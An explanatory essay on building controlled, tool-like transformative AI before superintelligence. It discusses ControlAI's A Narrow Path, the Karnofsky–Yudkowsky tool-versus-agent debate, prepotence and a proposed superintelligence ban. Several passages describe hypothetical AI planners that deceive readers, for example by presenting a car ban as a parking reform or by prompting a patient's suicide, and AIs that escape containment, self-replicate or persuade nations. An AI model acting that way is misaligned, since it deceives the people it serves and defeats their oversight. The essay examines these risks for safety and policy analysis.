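# Controlled transformative AI as a tool, and the case for building it before superintelligence

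## The proposal and the terms it uses

Controlled transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, yet acts on human instruction, stays within known limits, and remains open to correction and shutdown. Proponents want humanity to build it first and to put off superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to make superintelligence safe. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, made controlled transformative AI the last stage of its plan *A Narrow Path*, which it published in October 2024.

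By December 2026 the order of these steps has become a practical question. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved major mathematical results, some on problems that had been open for decades. The leading companies are openly pursuing superintelligence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes in *The Future is for Everyone* that people will be able to use superintelligence within the next few years, and he wants everyone to have it. Mion (2026) reported on the essay in August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. In October, Sam Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. By the end of November, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted AI labs to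 agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their position is considerably weaker than ControlAI's, since it accepts superintelligence and would only regulate how it advances.

### The basic terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted a name for the kind of AI that would matter most to its grantmaking. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human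 scientists do in developing some other technology that drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could drive the transition directly, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* stresses that the term refers to something far larger than what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a fourth industrial revolution.

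One of Karnofsky's examples is an AI that analyses the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky wanted the term "transformative AI" to cover such a system even though it might be poor at many other things. The proposal depends on such systems being possible, because if nothing short of superintelligence could transform the world, there would be no earlier stage worth stopping at. His definition separates transformative AI from superintelligence as concepts, but it does not show that real systems would be transformative without also being superintelligent. Karnofsky thought that an AI able to do most paid work would probably be far better than humans in some domains.

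Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) mentions leaked documents showing that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. His own "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones, which no living person can do. He gives the example of a research hospital where one system analyses all incoming patient data, keeps up with every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages the clinical trials and draws up the staff schedules, each at least as well as the hospital's best specialist. Aguirre wants to forbid AGI in this full sense, but he would allow general-purpose systems that perform at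 an average human level.

Definitions of superintelligence differ in their standard of comparison. Nick Bostrom, quoted by Karnofsky, defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". An AI that easily beat every individual expert but could not match all of them working together would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not by ControlAI's. Aguirre describes the minimum as a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed, with enormous memories and very good coordination.

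An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about an outcome. An AI that compares flights, pays for one and rearranges the traveller's meetings around it is an agent, whereas one that only lists flights leaves the action to the traveller. The difference is one of degree, and Aguirre calls a system more autonomous when it needs less input and oversight while it acts.

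Alignment and control are two different reasons to rely on a powerful AI. Alignment means making an AI's aims match what people want, so that they can trust it even when nobody can restrain it. Control means keeping an AI within limits that people set and enforce, whatever its aims are. Scott Alexander describes an example of each in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both come from Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, and he wrote some of its text. In the 2030s of the scenario, people control AIs by running them in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and by having guards search people at the doors for USB drives. Later, when researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over nuclear weapons, so that an AI can refuse a leader who tries to launch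 the missiles in a coup. This arrangement relies on alignment because nobody can overrule the AI.

Good behaviour alone does not establish alignment. Aguirre compares the problem to an employee who follows orders perfectly but has no commitment to the organisation's mission. An employer who keeps control can accept this, but one who plans to hand over control needs to know more than how well the employee follows orders.

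### Three phases and twenty years

*A Narrow Path*, by ControlAI, assumes that superintelligence could cause human extinction. It proposes a plan meant to solve this problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. The plan has three phases, numbered 0 to 2.

In Phase 0, called Safety, countries pass laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. The laws are meant to ensure four conditions: no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no AIs without known bounds, and a limit on general intelligence. In *Note 1*, a critique of the plan, starship006 (2024) considers these conditions fairly costly and likely to be unpopular.

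Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep those laws in force. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, said in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that a country restraining itself while others rush ahead will soon question why it should. The phase therefore sets up an international system with inspections to catch cheating and shared benefits to reward membership.

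In Phase 2, Flourishing, humanity builds transformative AI as a tool. Miotti bases the idea on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but imagines a much more powerful version that covers most of chemistry and biology. He also wants general systems with limits that their developers can demonstrate, which nobody yet knows how to build. Engineers can calculate how many cars a bridge will carry before building it, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, sometimes a year after release. The phase therefore begins with developing a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, just as physicists had to work out how to measure temperature. Miotti argues that if researchers could determine how much intelligence is too much, society could set a limit below that level, with a safety margin, and use everything under the limit.

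The 20-year figure is what Miotti calls a forcing function, not an estimate of how long alignment will take. Once a plan contains a figure, the people proposing it have to check whether all their measures together would really hold off superintelligence for that long, rather than rely on a general feeling that each one helps. He chose 20 years rather than five or 50 mainly because governments are slow. Treaties, new institutions and a new science all take years, people habitually underestimate such projects, and this deadline must not be missed. He thinks the work could go faster if everything went well, but says that people who know how long institutions take to build tend to find 20 years too short, if anything. He agreed when his interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that the underlying rule is to wait for as long as the problems remain unsolved, and that 20 years gives people something to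 unite around.

The 20-year figure is best read as a requirement for how long the defences must hold, not as a prediction that superintelligence will be safe in 2044. By the plan's estimate, superintelligence would arrive three to 15 years after 2024 without such measures, so the defences would have to last beyond even the latest date in that range.

Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expects a lot of it. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that, at current rates, even a society without superintelligence would automate the vast majority of its labour. That would already be transformative AI by Karnofsky's detailed definition, and it could arrive well before Phase 2, which is supposed to produce it. The plan therefore makes sense only if the emphasis is on "controlled". Phase 2 may not make AI's effects much larger, but it would give developers the engineering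 knowledge to state in advance what a system will and will not be able to do.

### What comes after the intermediate goal

To call controlled AI an intermediate goal suggests that something follows it. The proposals differ on whether anything has to.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. The governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the greatest human minds and put those AIs to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the scenario, say the cautious decade is also used to spread the technology's power widely and keep the whole process reversible. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should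 take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one. Astral Codex Ten says the intelligence explosion starts in 2040 for narrative flow, and that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure they have solved everything, people should give them until 2100.

ControlAI leaves the later goal open. Miotti talks about what people might do with transformative AI, from curing diseases to exploring the stars, but gives no date for resuming work on superintelligence. The group's current campaign, which *Designing the DIP* explains, seeks national bans on superintelligence and an international agreement to enforce them, with no date for lifting them. Aguirre writes more explicitly that humanity may eventually choose to build stronger and more independent systems, but only after it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately decides to.

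This changes the purpose of controlled AI. If superintelligence is merely postponed, controlled AI must help solve alignment before the agreement that holds the ceiling in place breaks down, and Plan A doubts that such an agreement would last fifty years. If the later goal stays open, alignment does not have to be solved by any particular date, or at all, but the limits have to hold indefinitely, and life under them has to be good enough that people do not want to remove them.

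The proposals also disagree about what developers may build. Aguirre's "Tool AI" can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Plan A permits by far the most. It would allow millions or even billions of AIs at the level of top human geniuses to do research under guard, including research on aligning their own successors. Miotti thinks the danger begins when an AI becomes as generally capable as a human, because it could then do AI research itself. ControlAI would therefore prohibit building the systems that Plan A relies on to make superintelligence safe.

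## What makes an AI system a tool rather than an agent

ControlAI hopes to build transformative AI as a tool, and Aguirre calls the kind he would permit Tool AI. But people have used "tool" in at least four senses, and a driverless car or a coding agent counts as a tool in only some of them. The idea began in 2011, when Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the danger of AI smarter than humans, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As Karnofsky understood it, the institute assumed that such an AI would act in the world to maximise some goal, so everything depended on giving it the right one. He thought developers could instead build an AI that did not act in the world.

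### Reporting an action instead of taking it

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) defined tools and agents by two short sets of instructions. Both first use a data set D to find the action A that would maximise a parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool describes the result to its user, including what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P.

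Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. D covers the roads and traffic, each possible A is a route, and P is a score that reflects factors such as distance and likely delays. The program compares several routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes it can change the settings to get another, or ignore the advice. Karnofsky considers the program far more intelligent than he is at planning routes, yet he sees no reason why it would try to trick him, because the package as a whole does not maximise anything. He grants that one could fit a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) to its behaviour, as one could to any behaviour, but his claim is that no such function drives how the program works.

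The same calculation can be used in a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it can also just list its best answers with a score for each. Programmers have this choice wherever the calculation is a separate step from what the software does with the result. Karnofsky believed this was true of nearly all existing software and, with less confidence, that it would be true of general intelligence too.

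He had worked out a more general version a year earlier in emails to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) includes the emails, which sketch the program. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed data set, and keeps whichever action has scored highest so far. The last line reports that action, much as Google Maps displays a route. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step would have to exceed what people and computers could already do, and when he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn picked that step.

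Tallinn argued that calculating is itself something a machine does in the world. He asked what would guarantee that a system given an extremely hard mathematical question would cause no harmful side effects while working on it, such as by seizing more hardware. Karnofsky's 2012 essay partly answers this for the related case of gathering data. The tool treats its existing data as fixed, and if more data would help, it tells the user so and explains how to collect them. This works if the program can act only through its report, but the report itself can still affect the world, and Karnofsky's critics concentrated on that.

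### When the report misleads its reader

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He thought the sketch left four things unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it models the world, how it finds good plans without checking every possible action, and how it explains a plan to a human. Even Google Maps cannot check every route. A general-purpose planner would have to use shortcuts, so its answers would depend on them as well as on the user's request.

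Explaining a recommendation is harder than it looks in the sketch. If the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search tree with billions of sequences of moves. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expects that after taking a dozen such answers on faith, users will demand plans they can understand. The program must then also optimise its effect on the reader's mind, which can go wrong. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient will soon and unavoidably die of it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the patient will commit suicide on reading this, which removes the disease at no cost.

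Whether a planner would do this depends on a detail that Karnofsky's instructions leave open. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, noticed that the prediction step could answer either of two questions: what happens if people carry out action A, or what happens if the program outputs A. Written as expected values, the planner could rank plans by

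E[P | people carry out A, D]

or rank messages m by

E[P | people read m, D].

Suppose a city asks for a plan to reduce road deaths. A ban on private cars would save 100 lives a year, but the council would certainly reject it. Speed cameras would save 60, and the council would adopt them with 90% probability. A planner that ranks plans by the lives they would save if adopted puts the ban first, describes it honestly, and lists the cameras below it. The council rejects the ban and adopts the cameras. A planner that ranks messages by the expected number of lives saved gives an honest description of the ban a score of 0 and an honest description of the cameras a score of 0.9 × 60 = 54. If it could present the ban as a minor parking reform that the council would pass with 90% probability, that message would score 0.9 × 100 = 90. It would choose the deceptive message, even though nobody designed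 it to deceive and it only prints text.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong considers a superintelligent planner that is asked to prevent human suffering. An agent might kill everyone, since the dead do not suffer. A tool is supposed to list that plan next to one for curing all diseases, so that people can choose the cure. Armstrong doubts that the list would be so readable. A real plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician, so people would have to judge it by the planner's own summary of where the steps lead. If the planner counts a summary as good when people in the future would agree that it was good, then a plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as a cure, could rank first. In his view, the criteria for a good summary play the role of an agent's goal and are as dangerous to get wrong. People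 cannot choose the criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they do not know what the summaries describe. They could train the planner on toy problems and spot-check some of its work, which Armstrong considers better than nothing but weak.

Armstrong also explains that requiring human approval filters out plans that people would stop in time. A planner would gain nothing by proposing to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, and so on through the population, because people would stop after the first murders at the latest. The remaining plans are those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late, which include both good plans and plans that only seem good. Armstrong concludes that a superintelligent tool would be slightly safer than a free agent.

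One commenter replied that Armstrong had described a different machine from Karnofsky's, because a tool correctly reports which plans have the highest P rather than trying to produce the output that maximises P. In the road example, it ranks plans rather than messages. This seems to be a correct reading of Karnofsky, and it answers the objection about deliberate trickery but not the one about summaries. If a plan is too complicated to understand, someone or something must still decide what to leave out of an honest report of it.

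Developments since 2012 have strengthened Armstrong's side of this exchange. Karnofsky pictured programmers writing the calculation and the report as separate steps. Aguirre describes modern AI as mostly an enormous set of inscrutable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the system scores well, and part of the score is human approval of its answers. Nobody writes the reporting step, and training on approval favours messages that people approve of, which brings the system closer to ranking messages whether or not its developers intended this. Developers can no longer rule out deception by reading the code, though this does not prove that any given model deceives its users. They can still separate a model's output from the execution of that output, because ordinary software controls what happens to the text the model produces.

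### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided AI systems differently in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), into four types that Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, from an online reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly to pursue long-term goals. A tool does not direct itself towards goals.

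The list defines oracles, genies and sovereigns by what they do, but tools by how they work internally. An oracle can therefore be either a tool or an agent that can act only by answering questions. A pocket calculator is a harmless oracle, superhuman at arithmetic. Karnofsky insisted on this difference because he thought the institute had discussed only oracles that were agents trapped in a box. Such an oracle might have reasons to use its answers to get out, whereas a tool would have no motives to contain.

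Bostrom thinks that oracles, genies and sovereigns could each more or less do the work of the others, so the choice between them does not limit what an AI can ultimately achieve. A genie could describe its planned actions and wait for the user's approval, and until then it would resemble an oracle. It is also not obvious which type is safest. A genie seems more dangerous than an oracle, but a sovereign depends less on the one person who gives the orders.

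Grace suggests placing all these systems on two scales: goal-directedness (how far an AI acts on a set of preferences) and oversight (how much continuing say people have in what it does). People usually imagine tools as having few goals and a lot of oversight, but an AI could lack both. She imagines one that reads scientific papers and writes good popular books without supervision, and without trying to bring about any particular result. She adds that a preview from a genie may be of little help when the genie has misunderstood its user's values, because it would have to know that the user might object to the detail that would ruin the plan in order to point it out.

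### Four definitions and six examples

The simplest definition is that a tool takes no actions. It follows from Karnofsky's instruction sets, and an outsider can check whether a system meets it by looking at what the system has access to. But it excludes much software that nobody worries about. Yudkowsky points out that computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without asking their users. The definition also counts a persuasive text generator as a tool, unless sending text to a reader is an action.

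Another definition is that a tool has no preferences about the state of the world, so it does not choose its outputs for their effects. A calculator gives the same sum whatever its user will do with it, and Karnofsky thought that Google Maps met this condition too. The lack of preferences is the reason for wanting tools, because a system without them has no motive to deceive anyone or prevent its own shutdown. But nobody can tell from a system's behaviour whether it meets the definition, since a patient manipulator may give the same answers as an honest adviser for years.

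Aguirre defines a tool by what it can do, as any system that lacks at least one of three properties he considers dangerous in combination, which are high autonomy, broad generality (the range of tasks) and great intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). *Engineering the future*, the chapter on Tool AI in his essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is only autonomous, a small language model is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo is only highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but also riskier, and would take a major effort to manage. Aguirre thinks tools can still be dangerous. He says a chainsaw can do terrible harm, but is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

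The same chapter also defines a tool as any system that stays under guaranteed human control. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not leave the key decisions to it. Where it acts by itself, there must be guarantees on what it can do, with a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Aguirre combines this requirement with the three properties. His glossary includes guaranteed control in the definition of Tool AI and lists competent but narrow and controllable agents among the examples, whereas Karnofsky would consider it a contradiction to call an agent a tool.

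Six systems show how far these definitions diverge.

| System | Takes no actions | Has no preferences about the world | Lacks high autonomy, generality or intelligence | Stays under guaranteed human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Tool | Tool | Tool: narrow and passive | Tool: scientists decide what to do with each prediction |
| A driverless car | Agent | Agent, though its preferences hardly reach beyond the trip | Tool: it can only drive | Tool if its maker can guarantee limits on its behaviour |
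| A chat model that answers questions | Tool | Unknown: it depends on what training produced | Tool: it waits for each request | Tool while its users make the decisions |
| The same model, called in a loop by scaffolding | Agent | Agent: the whole system works towards an outcome | Tool only while it stays well below the best experts | Not a tool without guaranteed limits on its actions |
| A coding agent that asks before each step | Agent, though it needs consent | Agent: it works towards a finished program | Tool: low autonomy | Tool if the user understands the steps and the software cannot skip the question |
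| A planner whose plans people always approve | Tool | Unknown: it depends on whether it ranks plans or messages | Doubtful: autonomous in all but form | Not a tool: people no longer decide |

Only AlphaFold is a tool on every definition, which may be why advocates of tool AI like to cite it. Karnofsky considers a driverless car clearly an agent, while Aguirre considers it an acceptable tool. Most people would agree with Aguirre, because a car that drives very well but can't do anything else poses no risk of taking over.

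A chat model changes from a tool to an agent when somebody adds scaffolding, the ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly and passes its outputs to other programs. The model's weights don't have to change. In March 2025 Aguirre thought that OpenAI's o3, with tools and scaffolding, might already rank with human experts in mathematics, programming and some of the hard sciences. Such systems are now closer to having all three of his properties than they were when he wrote. A definition of a tool that depends on one property being missing gives less protection as systems acquire that property.

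The coding agent and the planner in the last two rows are nearly opposite cases. Taken literally, Karnofsky's instructions make the coding agent an agent, because it executes actions, and the planner a tool, because it only reports them. Yet a programmer who reads each proposed step and sometimes refuses one still controls the coding agent, while people who approve every plan are in effect carrying out the planner's decisions. A joke under the repost of Karnofsky's argument illustrates the planner's case. A user asks for peace on earth, the tool reports "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later only the crickets are left.

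Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a good deal about what a person adds by approving a plan, and had not got far in stating it precisely. Approval adds safety to the extent that the approvers could recognise a bad plan and would then refuse it. An unbroken record of approvals does not show this, because the plans may all have been good. An organisation could measure it by submitting some deliberately bad plans and counting how many are approved. That would test the approvers only on the kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of, and Armstrong worries about harms that humans would not recognise from a summary.

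Each definition supports different arguments about AI policy. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) recounts the writer Gwern's argument that AIs limited to computation will lose out to more autonomous ones. By tools he means AIs that take no actions, and the leading models of 2026 do work as agents. Bengio's Scientist AI depends on the absence of preferences, because its promise is that it would have no reason to mislead anyone. A law against certain systems is easier to write in terms of autonomy, generality and intelligence, which inspectors can test without knowing an AI's preferences. ControlAI's controlled transformative AI and Plan A both need the definition by control. Plan A's AI researchers would count as tools only because guards and slow network connections keep them within limits.

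Arguments about tools go wrong when they take a conclusion that follows from one definition of "tool" and apply it to systems that meet a different one. For example, a system without preferences would have no motive to resist being switched off. If a driverless car or one of Plan A's researchers is a tool only in some other sense, its developers can't rely on that conclusion and have to show separately that they can switch it off.

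### Where the system ends

Tallinn saw early on that a tool can become part of an agent. In their 2011 emails, he asked Karnofsky to imagine a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the planner for which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The planner still only answers questions, but together the two programs form an agent pursuing that goal. Tallinn asked whether it would be easy to turn the planner into a genie or a sovereign by adding such a loop. Karnofsky replied "Probably though not definitely", since a program that only sends data might achieve less than a well-funded human with a body. He also remarked that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless they manage to connect the car to it, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. Companies have since built driverless cars that follow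 computed routes.

One can also draw the system's boundary more narrowly, around a single component. Karnofsky says that by Google Maps he means the complete software package, including the display. The search procedure inside that package looks for the best-scoring route, so taken alone it is a maximiser. Tallinn observed that nearly every AI contains some part with an explicit instruction to maximise something. Since tools contain maximisers and agents also contain tools, a sceptic may conclude that the label only reflects where someone chose to draw the boundary.

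This matters most for Aguirre, who wants to build powerful composite systems out of limited parts, with human oversight built in. None of the parts would be close to AGI, and each would qualify as a tool if tested alone. But the whole would be highly general and highly capable, which are two of the three dangerous properties, and it would avoid having all three only if people kept its autonomy low. In this case, checking for the three properties is not enough without a requirement of control, which is presumably why Aguirre adds that the composite must be strictly controllable.

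The objection succeeds against anyone who treats being a tool as a permanent property of a trained model. But the line around a system is not arbitrary, because the right place to draw it depends on what one wants to know. To find out how much can happen before anyone intervenes, one should include everything that runs between one human decision and the next: the model, the scaffolding, the other programs it can reach, and any employees who carry out its instructions without thinking about them. The chat model and the chat model in a loop are then two different systems, so it is consistent to call the first a tool and the second an agent. To find out whether an AI has preferences, it makes more sense to examine the model alone, since a model with aims of its own could bring them into any software that calls it.

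The gap between human decisions can be short or long, so being a tool is a matter of degree. Karnofsky suggested that developers could gradually give a tool more freedom to collect data by dropping particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A coding system might ask for approval of every command, then of every file, and eventually only of the finished program, with no obvious point at which it turns from a tool into an agent.

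Treating the difference between tools and agents as a matter of degree answers the sceptic, but it also means developers can turn a tool into an agent by small steps. Each time they remove a check, they rely on the system's record so far, which comes from tasks where mistakes were easy to see and did little harm. Armstrong made the same point about summaries, arguing that accurate summaries of toy problems do not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future of humanity. Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's general-purpose planner was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well short of humans in some crucial ability, or an oracle that seemed safe because everyone was picturing it in a narrow domain. A rule that permits tools and forbids agents would have to specify how long a system may run before a person decides something, and which actions must always wait for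 that decision.

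## Where transformative AI ends and superintelligence begins

Building controlled AI first makes sense only if an AI can be strong enough to transform the world but too weak to overpower it. People call an AI transformative because of its effects and superintelligent because of its abilities, so the two terms don't mark points on a single scale.

Software that did most paid jobs only as well as an average employee, at the same cost, would be transformative by Karnofsky's detailed definition. A superintelligence might change nothing if its developers ran it for an hour on a computer without a network connection, had it prove one theorem, and then erased it. An AI's effects depend on how many copies people run, what they use them for and what the copies can access, none of which a test of ability measures.

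This makes it hard to set a limit. A limit on ability may allow a mediocre system that does enormous damage because it is so widely used. A limit on effects avoids that problem, but nobody can observe the effects until after release, when it may be too late to prevent the damage.

### The part that humanity could not stop

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the term "prepotent" for an AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that humanity could neither stop nor reverse. A change counts as unstoppable only if no group of people alive at the time could halt it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it.

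Prepotent AI must have great impact, a requirement that roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Prepotent AI is therefore the part of transformative AI that humanity could not stop, which is the part the proposal would remove.

Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence, because an AI with only a few superhuman abilities might be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's definition. They name three abilities that might each be enough. An AI with technological autonomy could outperform the world's top scientists and engineers combined, and could then build other, prepotent AIs. An AI that copied itself fast enough could use up the Earth's resources before anyone intervened, much as a virus can kill an animal without being more intelligent than it. An AI with enough social skill could persuade nations to hand over their resources, suddenly or gradually.

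"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes the order in which humanity would lose its options. After a transformative AI is deployed, people may still be able to stop or reverse what follows. After a prepotent AI is deployed, they can't, though they may still be able to steer it. If conditions become unsurvivable, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. A system can pass any of these points after it is already in use, so inspecting it once before release is not enough.

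Prepotence leaves too much out to be a good standard for policy, though. Suppose hospitals, power grids and food deliveries all depend on an AI, and humanity could switch it off if every government accepted a year of blackouts. This AI would not be prepotent, yet in practice nobody would stop it. Critch and Krueger themselves mention a category of AI that leads to extinction even though humanity could have prevented extinction at every point. Controlled transformative AI has to meet a stricter test. Some existing institution must be able to stop it without everyone's agreement and without causing more disruption than people would actually accept.

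Calling a system prepotent also means predicting what would happen after it is deployed. Critch and Krueger list failing to recognise prepotence beforehand among the mistakes that could lead to catastrophe. A regulator needs properties that somebody can check before deployment.

### What the four conditions exclude

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* tries to supply such properties in the four conditions of its Safety phase.

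The condition "No AIs improving AIs" is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI and each generation speeds up the next. The clearest case is a model that designs and trains its own successor. If this were allowed, a system safely below a ceiling at one inspection could be far above it at the next. More ordinary cases are harder to judge, such as a coding assistant that fixes a bug in a company's training software. A commenter under ControlAI's post on *A Narrow Path* suspected that the condition would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful, and that it would address few dangers that the other three did not. ControlAI replied that it had worked out a definition for the policy that enforces the condition, and asked whether the commenter still found the condition too onerous after reading that policy.

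Which systems the condition rules out depends on whether it covers what an AI does or what it could do. A drug-discovery system would be allowed under a ban on using AI to improve AI, provided its owners used it only for drug discovery. It would probably be excluded if the ban covered any AI that could improve AI, because designing drugs involves programming, statistics and planning experiments, which also make up much of AI research.

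The condition against AIs that can break out of their environment covers systems that can get around the software and network barriers containing them. It also protects the other conditions, since inspectors can't examine or switch off a copy they don't know about. Whether an AI meets the condition depends partly on the barriers. The same model might escape from a carelessly configured server but not from a machine with no outside connection, so developers can comply by building a weaker model or stronger barriers.

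"No unbounded AIs" excludes any AI whose developers cannot say before deployment what it will and will not be able to do. The condition does not limit how strong a system can be. AlphaFold is superhuman but passes because it only predicts protein structures, while a mediocre general-purpose model could fail. This is probably the most demanding of the four conditions today, since by Miotti's own account developers often discover a model's abilities after training it. If enforced literally, it would rule out most general-purpose models now in use.

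The last condition limits general intelligence so that AI systems cannot reach superhuman levels, as starship006 reports in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024). It allows great ability in a narrow field but restricts how capable a general system can be. Miotti would set the limit lower than this wording requires, at about the human level.

These conditions deal fairly well with two of Critch and Krueger's three dangerous abilities. The ban on AIs improving AIs removes the most worrying use of technological autonomy, and an AI that cannot leave its environment cannot copy itself across the world. They deal less well with the third, social skill. A system that only writes political messages, and persuades most people who read them, could meet all four conditions and still help somebody take over a country. It improves no AI, stays on its server, and has little general intelligence, and its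 makers can state exactly what it does.

### Measuring intelligence

The limit on general intelligence depends on the science of intelligence that *A Narrow Path* proposes developing, because regulators cannot yet measure how close a system is to the limit. A usable measure would have to give comparable results for systems built in different ways. It would also have to work before training, because a developer who measures only the finished model may already have built something forbidden.

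Until such a measure exists, regulators can count compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it in advance, and large amounts require large, expensive data centres. But compute only contributes to a model's intelligence and does not measure it, because better training methods make a model more capable on the same compute.

ControlAI wants its defences to last 20 years, and a fixed compute limit could become much less restrictive in that time. Suppose regulators limit training to 10²⁵ operations, and better methods halve the compute needed for any given ability every year. After 20 years, the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, so a model trained within the limit could do what would have taken about 10³¹ operations at the start. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, regulators would have to lower the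 limit to about 10¹⁹ operations.

Training compute also doesn't account for later improvements, such as scaffolding or giving the model more time to work on a problem. A sensible measure would therefore cover what a model can do both on its own and with improvements that users could easily make.

### A ceiling in a bill before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines the same boundary in legal terms. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would ban a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

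The wording seems to have changed shortly before the bill appeared. Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar released a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill itself as banning AI that exceeds human cognition. The earlier wording would also have banned AI that only matched humans across those domains, which is roughly where Miotti would draw the line.

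The bill's definition based on destroying or disempowering humanity is close to prepotence, because it depends on what a system could do to people rather than on how intelligent it is, but the two differ. An AI that could plan and carry out a deadly pandemic would count as superintelligent under the bill even if it were poor at everything else. A machine that copied itself uncontrollably without planning anything could be prepotent without meeting either of the bill's definitions.

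The bill also bans systems that are not yet superintelligent but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, as Del Schlangen explains in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also reports that the list includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

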